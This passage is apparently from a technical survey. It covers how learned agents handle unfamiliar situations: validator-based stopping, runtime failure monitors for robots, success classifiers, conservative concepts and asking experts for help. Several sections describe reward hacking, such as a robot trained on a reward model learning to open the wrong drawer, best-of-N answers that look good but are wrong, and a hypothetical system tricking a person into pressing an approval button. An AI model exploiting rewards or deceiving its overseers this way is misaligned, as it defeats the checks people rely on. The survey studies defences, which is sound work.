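Suppose every demonstration took place on dry roads. A policy that always brakes 30 metres before a bend and one that brakes earlier on ice fit the demonstrations equally well. If the first is the base policy and the second is a validator, the car drives normally until it approaches a bend on an icy road, and stops there.

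The validators have to stand in for the policies that the method leaves out. For any policy in the version space, there should be few recordings in which it disagrees with the base policy before any validator does. The expert's policy is in the version space, so on most runs the agent stops before taking an action that the expert wouldn't. Until then it has done exactly what the expert would have done, and so has performed equally well.

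Goel and colleagues prove that sets of at most 20 validators, drawn from a suitable distribution, keep the average share of late stops below 5%. Their proof uses a symmetry argument. If the method draws 21 policies independently from the same distribution, the chance that one particular policy disagrees with the base policy before the other 20 do is at most 1 in 21. The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the task or the number of policies in the class. The method combines several such sets to turn this bound on the average into a guarantee that holds with high probability.

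Let |Π| be the number of policies in the class, n the number of recordings of each kind, δ the allowed probability of failure, and k = log₂(5/δ), rounded up. If n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the stopping rate in the training environment is at most

6 √(6k ln|Π| / n)

and so is the extra cost in the new environment, measured as a share of the largest total cost that a run can have. With a million policies, a million recordings of each kind and δ = 1%, the bound is about 16%. Reducing it to 1.6% would take 100 million recordings of each kind.

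The length of the task does not appear in this formula. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would, in Goel and colleagues' analysis, multiply the data required by the square of the length. Length can still matter through the largest total cost. If every step can cost 1, that total grows with the number of steps, but if the only cost is a single one for a crash, it stays the same however long the drive is.

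As in PQ learning, the agent may stop arbitrarily often in the new environment unless that environment resembles the old one. If the distributions of the expert's recorded runs in the two environments differ by a total variation distance d (0 for identical distributions, 1 for ones that never overlap), the bound on the stopping rate rises by d.

An expert may also act partly at random, in which case single disagreements mean little. For such experts, SeqRejectron adds up small differences between the probabilities that two policies give to each action. The difference at one step is

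1 − Σ_a √(p(a) q(a))

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for action a. If one policy chooses left or right with equal probability and the other chooses left 90% of the time, the difference is about 0.11. With a limit of 0.5, the agent would stop at the fifth such step. This version needs considerably more data.

A variant allows the expert's policy to be outside the chosen class. If the best policy in the class differs from the expert's at least once in a fraction Δ of runs, the guarantees weaken in proportion to √Δ. Even a small mismatch can matter, since √Δ is 10% when Δ is 1%.

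### Tests in five environments

Goel and colleagues tested a practical approximation. They trained several policies on 30 demonstrations, kept the most accurate ones, and used committees of three validators. They set the stopping threshold using only the training environment, aiming for a stopping rate of at most 5%. When the agent stopped, the expert took over for the rest of the run. A clone that never stops scores lower than the expert, and the table shows how much of that gap this arrangement closed.

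| Environment | What changed | Gap recovered | Runs stopped in training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

The recovered share includes the expert's work after each handover, so an agent that always handed over at the first step in the new environment would recover 100%. Goel and colleagues note that a large shift can make their agent stop in nearly every run. The evidence that the method distinguishes between the two environments is its low stopping rates in the training environment.

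Selecting validators carefully clearly helped only in Pendulum. There, with a 5% stopping rate in the training environment, a random committee of the same size left 27% of the gap, while SeqRejectron left 0.2%. In the other four environments, random committees and a simple vote among the trained policies did about equally well.

It mattered more whether the validators could disagree with the base policy at all. In BipedalWalker, validators trained only on resampled demonstrations recovered 16% of the gap, while those also trained to disagree on the new recordings recovered 51%. In an easier setting of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training situation, so the resampled clones all learned that action and never stopped.

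The full method also failed under some changes. When BipedalWalker's motors kept 60% of their torque, or when the walker faced wind, the method recovered only 11–14% of the gap. After a single shove at the start of a run, it recovered nothing, because the later situations looked like those in training. In a version of Space Invaders where the expert always took its most likely action, handing over late did worse than never handing over, because the agent had already reached situations from which the expert could not recover.

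The most demanding assumption is that someone has already recorded the expert in the new environment. Such recordings may not exist before deployment, and an agent facing conditions that no expert has encountered could not use the method. The handover results also assume that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

### Unfamiliarity and failure

Runtime monitors for robots do not need recordings of the expert in the new environment. They compute a warning score while the robot works and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Much recent work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers often adapt a VLA to particular tasks by training it further on demonstrations.

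An unfamiliarity score is an imperfect basis for the warning because it doesn't directly measure whether the robot will fail. A robot may put a new kind of cup on a shelf without difficulty, yet drop a familiar one. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, adds that robot failures often come from several related errors over time, which a score for a single image does not fully capture.

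Agia divides failures into erratic behaviour, such as switching back and forth between two ways around an obstacle, and steady behaviour that makes no progress, such as stalling. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, uses a separate detector for each. The policy plans several actions ahead but carries out only the first few before planning again, so successive plans overlap in time. To detect erratic behaviour, Sentinel adds up the differences between the plans' action probabilities where they overlap. To detect a lack of progress, it gives a video of the robot to a vision-language model and asks whether the task is advancing. Together, the two detectors caught over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks by policies that generate actions by removing noise.

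### Where the warning comes from

Many monitors learn only from successful runs, which are easier and safer to collect than failures. FAIL-Detect mainly detects unfamiliar observations, because it estimates how probable the robot's current observations are under a model of successful runs and treats improbable ones as a warning.

The monitor in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm if the network's features have a large Mahalanobis distance from those in the training data, a sign of unfamiliar input, or if successive plans persistently disagree. It measures disagreement relative to the robot's speed, since a one-centimetre change matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. Comparing plans worked well when the robot moved jerkily, while feature distance was better at catching robots that kept retrying the same action.

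Zhao and colleagues' TimelyDAgger uses the features that pass from the VLA's image-and-language component to the part that generates actions. It finds the main directions in which these features vary during successful demonstrations and measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside them. An expert's first actions after taking over help adjust the threshold for later runs.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate progress instead of unfamiliarity. They label each moment of a successful run with the fraction of time remaining, then fit a linear formula that predicts this number from the VLA's internal activations. During use, the warning score is

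estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

where t is the current step and μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. An estimate of 0.8 at that point gives a score of 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule.

Other monitors also need failed runs. SAFE trains a small classifier on the VLA's internal features to predict whether a run will fail. It gives every moment the label of the whole run, so it treats a competent grasp as an example of failure if the robot later drops the object. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this using only the outcome of each run. Its training requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and requires the average after the rise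 to exceed the average before it.

*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) describes a system that chooses whether to act, reason further or abstain before the robot moves. It compares the features of the first image and the instruction with those from successful runs, and a small network uses the comparison to make the choice. If the network chooses to reason, the language component of the vision-language-action model adds a description of the scene to the instruction, and the system decides again. Failed runs serve as training examples for abstention, so the network learns what this robot cannot do as well as what it has not seen.

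### Results on unseen tasks

Every image from a new task is somewhat unfamiliar, even when the robot does the task well. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the effect by training monitors on three of six simulated tasks and testing them on the other three, for all 20 possible splits. AUROC here is the chance that a failed run gets a higher warning score than a successful one.

| Monitor | Needs failed runs? | AUROC, all tasks in training | AUROC, unseen tasks |
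|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect on camera images | no | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| FAIL-Detect on internal features | no | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| SAFE, judging each moment separately | yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier moments | yes | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Progress Probes | no | 0.91 | 0.90 |

FAIL-Detect lost most of its advantage over guessing on unseen tasks, whereas the monitors that predict failure or progress lost little. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. With a VLA called OpenVLA, FAIL-Detect's score fell from 66% on seen tasks to 55% on unseen ones, even though the researchers had extended it to use failed runs. SAFE fell from 82% to 78%, and Hide-and-Seek from 85% to 83%. With another VLA, π0.5, on different simulated tasks, Hide-and-Seek fell from 86% to 71%, so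 failure data does not guarantee that a monitor will work as well on unseen tasks.

In tests on a real robot arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues scored individual moments instead of whole runs. Progress Probes had an average AUROC of 0.81 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.69 for the better version of FAIL-Detect and 0.60 for the better version of SAFE. The results for single tasks are unstable because each task had only 20 runs. For pouring coffee beans, Progress Probes had an AUROC of 0.26 when the task was included in training and 0.84 when it was not. Bhardwaj and colleagues think this task is difficult because a robot can spill beans by chance while moving normally, and the spill takes up little of the image.

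The other monitors were tested more on altered versions of tasks than on new ones. Izzo and colleagues changed the objects, positions, instructions or surroundings. With the VLA π0, their monitor abstained on 95% of the runs that would have failed and allowed 92% of those that would have succeeded. The figures were 90% and 89% for SAFE, and 75% on both measures for FAIL-Detect.

Across two VLAs in simulation, 641 of the system's 682 abstentions (94%) prevented a failure. Many of these decisions were easy because, under the most severe changes, the weaker VLA succeeded in only 2 of 240 runs without the system. In the remaining simulation tests, 226 of 251 abstentions (90%) prevented a failure. On a real robot, 34 of 40 (85%) did.

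Seligmann et al. and Zhao et al. report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a monitor that catches every failure without a false alarm. A random monitor's score equals the share of runs that fail, so these scores are not comparable with AUROC. VLA-FAIL averaged 0.94 with one VLA and 0.72 with another on a large set of altered simulated tasks. TimelyDAgger's monitor scored between 0.61 and 1.00 when objects changed in position, orientation or type, and beat the other monitors in 13 of 15 settings.

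### How early the alarm comes

An alarm is most useful if it comes before the damage. Bhardwaj and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to give false alarms on 5% of successful runs, then measured how many failures it had detected by different points in the run. The test included no unseen tasks.

| Share of run elapsed | Progress Probes | SAFE, separate moments | SAFE, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
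| 25% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 50% | 19% | 8% | 37% |
| 75% | 54% | 41% | 59% |
| 100% | 64% | 77% | 72% |

At this threshold, the best of the three monitors still missed almost a quarter of failures, and most alarms came in the second half of the run. Alarm times were measured from the start of the run, so they do not show how much warning the monitors gave before the robot went wrong. Park and colleagues compared alarms with the start of the failure and found that Hide-and-Seek usually raised its alarm near that moment. An alarm at that point may be soon enough to stop a robot from retrying a failed grasp forever, but not to prevent it from dropping a glass.

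Progress Probes are slow partly because a robot has to fall behind before the score rises. The score also rises when a run lasts longer than usual. If successful runs average 200 steps, a run still going at step 300 gets a score of 0.6 even when the probe estimates that only a tenth of the task remains. Failed runs tend to last longer, so elapsed time may account for some of the monitor's high AUROC on whole runs.

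Seligmann and colleagues use a measure that combines precision with detection time and counts a missed failure as if the monitor had caught it at the end. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better. On the altered simulated tasks, VLA-FAIL scored 0.18 with one VLA and 0.47 with the other. Izzo and colleagues' system gives the longest warning because it decides before the robot moves, but it cannot react if someone bumps the table halfway through.

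Developers usually set a monitor's threshold from successful runs. This limits false alarms but, as with unfamiliarity scores, does not limit missed failures. Good results with one robot policy also may not carry over to another. On the altered tasks, comparing the probabilities of successive plans, as Sentinel does, gave a nearly perfect precision-recall score with one VLA but only 0.45 with π0.5. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulated tasks, which also used π0.5, this method had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

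Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the robot's features and plans may both look normal. The CoinRun agent would pose the same problem, because its plans would probably be consistent. A progress estimate learned from training runs could also show it finishing on schedule.

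## Searching for outcomes that match the examples

Rare errors in a learned goal matter much more when an agent searches for the best outcome than when a monitor judges whatever situation a robot happens to reach, because the searching agent chooses its own situations. A success classifier is a model trained on examples of success that scores how well a new outcome matches them. Suppose it wrongly accepts one bad outcome in 10,000. These errors would be hard to notice in a random stream of outcomes. But if an agent can choose among a million outcomes and only ten are real successes, the classifier will also accept about 100 false ones, so an agent that picks any accepted outcome will usually pick a false one.

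Choosing the highest score also selects for errors in the outcome's favour. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each score as true quality plus an error that averages zero over all candidates. If the errors are no more extreme than a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average error of the top-scoring candidate out of K is at most

σ √(2 ln K)

With σ = 1, this limit is 2.1 for ten candidates, 3.7 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million. A more thorough search can therefore do more damage even with the same scoring model.

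Taylor and colleagues explain why the results can be so strange by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He points out that if a goal depends on only some of the variables, a system that maximises it will often push the others to extreme values. A rule that ignores size can therefore lead the system to produce tiny screwdrivers.

### Learning from success states alone

The method that Eysenbach and colleagues developed for agents that learn from success states doesn't train a separate reward model. It trains a classifier C(s, a) to estimate whether taking action a in state s will lead to success later. The ratio w = C / (1 − C) serves as the estimated chance of future success, with later successes counting for less. Training repeats three steps:

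1. Let the agent act, and store what happened.
2. Train the classifier to output 1 for the success examples. For each stored step, train it towards γw′ / (1 + γw′), where w′ is the ratio at the next step and γ is a discount slightly below 1.
3. Adjust the agent to prefer actions that the classifier scores highly.

If γ is 0.9 and w′ is 0.5, the target is 0.31, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.45. The estimate passes backwards from the success examples and shrinks by 10% at each step. An agent can learn that grasping a drawer handle is useful, even though its examples show only open drawers, because grasping often comes before opening.

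With 200 success examples per task, the method learned to pick objects from a bin and to hammer a nail, while the earlier methods in the comparison made no progress on either task. It also learned to reach for objects whose size changed every time, so the agent couldn't just recreate a scene from its examples. However, the classifier's probabilities were poorly calibrated, so they would be unreliable for deciding when to abstain.

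For the problem of the high and low shelves, the worst-case version imagines an adversary who chooses how often the user visited each state, so as to make the agent look as bad as possible. The adversary gives less weight to success examples that the agent often reaches and more weight to those it neglects. The agent's best response is to minimise the squared Hellinger distance

H² = Σ_s (√p(s) − √q(s))²

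where p is the distribution of the success examples and q is that of the states the agent visits. If half the examples show the high shelf and half the low one, a robot that ends up at each shelf equally often has a distance of 0. One that uses only the low shelf has a distance of 0.59. The worst-case robot therefore keeps using both shelves, which protects it if some of the examples later turn out to be mislabelled.

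In theory, neither version gives any credit for states that could never appear among the success examples, but in practice a neural network has to estimate where those states begin, and the agent will find places where the estimate is wrong.

### Feeding the agent's own states back

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) warned in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* that an agent can learn to exploit a success classifier. This can happen if the classifier is trained to distinguish success examples from states visited by an agent that acts at random. A random agent never reaches most of the states that a trained one can, so the classifier has no negative examples from those states.

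A method called VICE keeps retraining the classifier with the agent's latest states as negative examples. If the agent finds a state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that state soon becomes a negative example and its score falls. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away. It finished an average of 2.71 metres from the spot with a fixed classifier and 0.64 metres with VICE. VICE also brought a robot arm much closer to its goal in a pushing task.

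This repair is only partial. The correction comes after the agent has found the exploit, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be in a kitchen. The agent's real successes also become negative examples. The classifier can also become too good at spotting differences, as Taylor and colleagues point out about a similar scheme in which one system makes screwdrivers and another tries to tell them from the originals. If the first system lacks the exact shades of paint, the second can always tell the copies from the originals, however good the copies are. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) notes that a very accurate classifier in VICE may give the robot little reward to learn from. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) extended VICE by adding questions to the user.

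### Opening the wrong drawer

Many robot developers now use general reward models, which score a video of the robot against a written instruction. These models make mistakes on ordinary runs. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it. It gave only 2 out of 5 to a run that successfully opened a drawer.

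*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a robot trains on such scores. The robot had to open the middle drawer, and a model called Robometer provided the reward. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded and the percentage that failed by opening the upper drawer instead.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
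|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| True task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on re-rendered video | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Robometer raised both figures, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have thought the training was working. Testing the reward model beforehand would not have helped much either. Its AUROC was 0.85 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.54 for separating successes from wrong-drawer runs. The overall figure was high because the robot achieved little in most of the failed runs, which made them easy to tell from successes.

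Training makes an outcome more common if its score beats the average of the outcomes it could replace. Suppose training holds the robot near its original behaviour with a strength β. In the ideal case, the new probability of each run is proportional to

old probability × e^(score / β)

Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. If every run had its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to about 30% of runs, and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to about 23%. Wrong-drawer runs would become more common even though successes score higher, because both groups would replace low-scoring failures.

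Developers can apply this rule before training, by running the initial robot, labelling the outcomes and comparing their average scores. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. In one arrangement of a cube task, Luo and colleagues predicted that stacking the wrong cube would become more common, and it rose from 20% to 69% of runs. In two other arrangements they predicted no increase, and training eliminated the mistake. But the check works only for failures that someone has thought to label.

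A stricter threshold is a simpler defence. *VLAW* (2026) counts a robot's run as successful only if the reward model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. This helps when false successes score lower than real ones. In a set of drawer runs, however, Robometer's success probability passed a threshold of 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer runs but only 73% of successful runs, so a stricter threshold may reject real successes and keep wrong-drawer runs.

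The repair in the table's last row removes the reason for the high score. After each simulated run, the researchers put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position, rendered the video again and had Robometer score the new video. In it, a robot that had opened the upper drawer seemed to have done nothing. The repair needs no labels, but it does need a simulator and an instruction that names the right object.

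### Picking the best of many answers

Language models can search more simply by generating N answers and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried this with up to 512 answers from a small Llama model. Accuracy rose with N and then fell, as the highest-scoring answers were increasingly ones that looked good but were wrong.

Their remedy is a form of pessimism, which means lowering the scores of outcomes that the scoring model may be unable to judge. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions tend to be worse on unusual ones, so they subtract the prediction error from the reward:

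cautious score = reward − λ × prediction error

| Test | Reward only, best N | Reward only, N = 512 | Cautious score, N = 512 | Prediction error only, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The small network trained only on answers to GSM8K problems, so its training data didn't cover the other two tests. On those tests, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and choose the answer whose features the network predicted most accurately. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and also wasn't in the requested format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. Making the small network more powerful didn't help,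 apparently because it then predicted the features of unusual answers well too.

Another common defence averages the scores of several reward models, so that an answer has to fool most of them. Averaging removes errors that differ between models but keeps those they share. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were worth about 1.5. They also prove that nobody can detect the shared part from the scores alone. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were better. Disagreement between the models therefore can't reveal this error.

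When five models scored 32 candidate answers to each mathematics problem, averaging their scores made the winning scores much less inflated than using a single model, but raised the share of correct answers by only about 3 percentage points. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the candidates. Neither taking the lowest of the five scores nor subtracting a penalty for disagreement was detectably better than the plain average.

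Caution at one stage of training may not carry over to the next. In Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues' *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), the language model that stayed closest to its starting behaviour in early training showed the most reward hacking (gaining score without gaining quality) later. This is weak evidence, because the study compared only three settings and the gap between score and true performance was negative most of the time.

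### Conservative concepts and plans

All these defences are meant to limit the damage from a rule that accepts too much. Arbital proposes learning a conservative concept instead, a simple rule that accepts as little as possible beyond the positive examples.

In the burrito problem, an advanced AI sees five burritos and five other objects, and has to make a new burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the other objects is a poisoned burrito, the simplest rule that fits the examples need not exclude poison. The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might still accept one containing ricin and, if they ruled that out too, one containing radioactive iodine. A conservative rule might exclude all three without anyone having to think of them, because none of the five good burritos contained them.

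Training can only penalise mistakes on the examples it has. One commenter on the article suggests an ordinary classifier that counts false positives 100 times as heavily as false negatives, but if no example contains ricin, accepting ricin adds no penalty at any weight. A conservative concept needs a penalty on how much the rule accepts, such as open space risk.

The rule also has to describe burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns to put food in a room using signals from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button. It could satisfy all three by showing the camera a printed photograph of a sandwich, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale and tricking the person into pressing the button.

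Conservative planning applies the same idea to methods. To make a burrito, the AI would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than build nanomachines. If an unusual step would make the plan much better, the AI could flag it for the user to check before acting. The user would then have only a few steps to check, but would still have to understand them.

Arbital itself warns that a strong search may get around a "conservative" restriction, because the set of outcomes that count as ordinary may still include a few dangerous ones, and an AI looking for the extreme case within that set could find them. One suggested defence is to treat an outcome as unusual if no other ordinary outcome has the special property that the search is looking for. Arbital notes that this could become circular, since every planned event is special in that the AI planned it. Yu and colleagues' experiment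 is a small test of a similar idea, but choosing among 512 answers is a much weaker search than the kind Arbital warns about.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could contain only the unambiguous positives, which would make it the set of cases that every plausible rule accepts. But they question whether "conservative concept" is a natural category or just a name for whatever matches people's intuitions.

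### Listing the possible extensions

Open-category classification, another name for open-set recognition, lets a classifier answer "none of these". That answer can stop an agent in a new situation, but it doesn't settle what the agent's goal means there. In concept extrapolation, the system lists the ways its goal could extend to the new situation, then combines them or asks which one is right.

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, who works on this approach, describes an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad". When it sees an unsmiling face marked "happy", it should produce two candidate goals, one about faces and one about text.

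This is difficult because the examples contain far more than two features. In another of Armstrong's examples, each picture shows two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see a top digit and a bottom digit, but any curve in either digit would also separate the classes. Unlabelled pictures show which distinctions matter. If many of them have a zero above a one, the system should treat the top and bottom digits as separate features, but it need not distinguish between features that always vary together.

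*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested a proprietary algorithm called ACE on the game in which agents had learned to run right instead of getting the coin. After training on the usual levels, the agent explored 50 levels with coins in random places, without receiving any reward. ACE then produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at one picture for each candidate and said which was correct.

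| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one question | 71.7% |

One well-chosen question gave the agent information that 100,000 training levels had not. The agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which the ordinary agent didn't do. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The test was also favourable, because only two goals mattered and the agent could explore safely before it had to choose.

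Without a person to ask, a system can look for outcomes that are reasonably good under every candidate goal. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidates' scores. If one outcome scores 100 and 1 under two candidates and another scores 20 under both, the first has the higher average but the second has the higher sum of logarithms. The method fails when the candidates are opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines one goal of always having a high bank balance and another that is the same until a blockchain reaches a certain length, then reverses. After that point, nothing satisfies both. Armstrong would ignore such a reversal unless there were some evidence for it, and describes the mixing method as a placeholder. The method also offers no protection if the intended goal is not among the candidates.

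### What narrowness excludes

A narrow rule rejects good new solutions along with bad ones, because the examples don't distinguish between them. Luo and colleagues found this when they tried a stricter repair that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved. It failed on the drawer task because successful runs also nudged the other drawers. Yu and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier method that kept the selected answers close to the model's usual ones. It prevented the decline at large N, but it also rejected better answers that were only slightly unusual.

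How much the rule limits the robot depends on which kinds of novelty it restricts. VICE compares only states, not how the robot reached them, so a robot may find its own way of opening a door as long as the door ends up open as in the examples. Conservative planning also restricts the method, so it would rule out many such discoveries unless a user approved them.

Some goals require an outcome that no example shows. Taylor and colleagues describe an AI planning a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. They expect its operators to approve of a plan that rents computers to search through possible remedies, and to reject one that fills the world with robotic laboratories and damages the biosphere. A conservative planner could use only familiar methods, such as renting computers, while still considering unfamiliar drugs. Someone would then have to test any unfamiliar drug it proposed, since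 how much a drug differs from existing ones doesn't show whether it is a cure or a poison.

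## What a system does after it abstains

A classifier that abstains can leave a photograph unlabelled until someone looks at it, but a moving car must still brake, carry on or pull over, and each has consequences. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask the company's staff to confirm that choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests formed a backlog and the late replies added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Some blocked other robotaxis, and Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology,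 notes that staff may have had to free particular cars before they could free others.

### Fallbacks and what they require

A fallback is what a system does instead of the task after it abstains. Each fallback depends on something that may be missing in an unfamiliar situation.

| Fallback | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A state in which staying still is safe | The car is in the middle of a junction |
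| Undo | Reversible actions and a record of them | The agent has already sent the email |
| Take a known safe action | An action that is safe here too | The car should pull over, but there is no free kerb |
| Ask | Time to wait, and a helper who knows the answer | Hundreds of cars ask at once |
| Hand over | A helper who can take control immediately | The driver is asleep |

Someone who answers a system's question needs to know the answer, while someone who takes control also needs the skill to act and enough time to understand the situation. In the Space Invaders test described earlier, a late handover did worse than none because the expert could no longer recover. A system may also need a second fallback for when nobody answers. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), an early study of agents that should ask for help only when it is available, tests a simple version of this.

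An agent that plans to undo its actions has to know which ones it can undo. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes earlier work that infers this from the order of events. If the agent sees intact glasses break but never sees broken ones become intact, it can infer that breaking a glass is irreversible. But the examples may mislead it here too. A robot that has only seen drawers being opened might conclude that it can't close one.

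### CoinRun with a helper

An agent that has learned the wrong goal could still do the right thing if it asked for help at the right moment. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and let it request the expert's action at any step. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. Requests didn't reduce the score, so the researchers compared methods for deciding when to ask at equal request rates.

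The researchers first tested five signals computed from the agent's action probabilities, such as the highest probability and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the actions. The agent asked when a signal showed more uncertainty than a chosen percentile of its values on the training levels. All five signals improved the score, even when the agent asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others.

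However, the agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. With a threshold that 20% of training steps would have crossed, it asked on about 20% of steps in the new levels. By this measure, the agent was no more uncertain overall than it had been in training.

Next, the researchers tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that maps its training data into a small sphere and treats inputs far from the centre as unfamiliar. It did better than the action probabilities when it used the agent's internal features, but barely better when it used the raw picture, in which the coin takes up very few pixels.

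Asking for help with the same probability at every step clearly beat using action probabilities to decide when to ask, and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many of them come early, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. The detector that used internal features also spread its requests throughout the level, and the researchers found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin.

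To see how much better asking could be, they trained two more policies, directly on the new levels, to choose which agent should act at each step. Both far outperformed every other method and even the expert acting alone. The policy given the picture asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the first agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

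Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin, because nothing in training required it to. The evidence is indirect, and the agent may have represented the coin to some degree, since the coin had some influence on it in the original experiment. The success of the ledge strategy also shows that the internal features contained enough information to time requests well. But the policy had to practise on the new levels with the expert to learn that ledges mattered, which a deployed agent usually can't do beforehand.

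### A wider test of yielding control

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 19 environments, including CoinRun, grid mazes and simulated robot arms. Their agent decides at each step whether it or the expert should act, so it can also take back control. Each step the expert takes reduces the reward by a fraction α of the average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that delegates every step receives roughly zero net reward.

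The agent has no access to the expert before deployment, so its developers need another way to choose a threshold for when it should ask the expert. Danesh and colleagues train a weaker copy of the agent on fewer levels and use the full agent as the copy's expert. They pick the threshold that works best for this pair on the training levels. Developers need a rough estimate of how badly the agent will do in deployment, so that they can make the copy about equally bad.

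Methods that used this procedure gave the best result in 14 of the 19 environments, but no single method of the 23 compared was best in more than three. Random asking again did surprisingly well. Action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, so Deep SVDD's advantage in the earlier CoinRun study did not generalise.

Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test made little difference in most environments, but replacing the methods with a policy trained on the test greatly improved results in 10 environments. As with selective prediction, a better threshold couldn't make up for a signal that ranked the moments badly. All the experts were programs that answered instantly and never got tired, so the same methods would probably work less well with people.

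### Guarantees for an agent with a mentor

Most theories of learning by trial and error assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. Suppose that one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent that can learn only by trying the actions cannot guarantee a good result.

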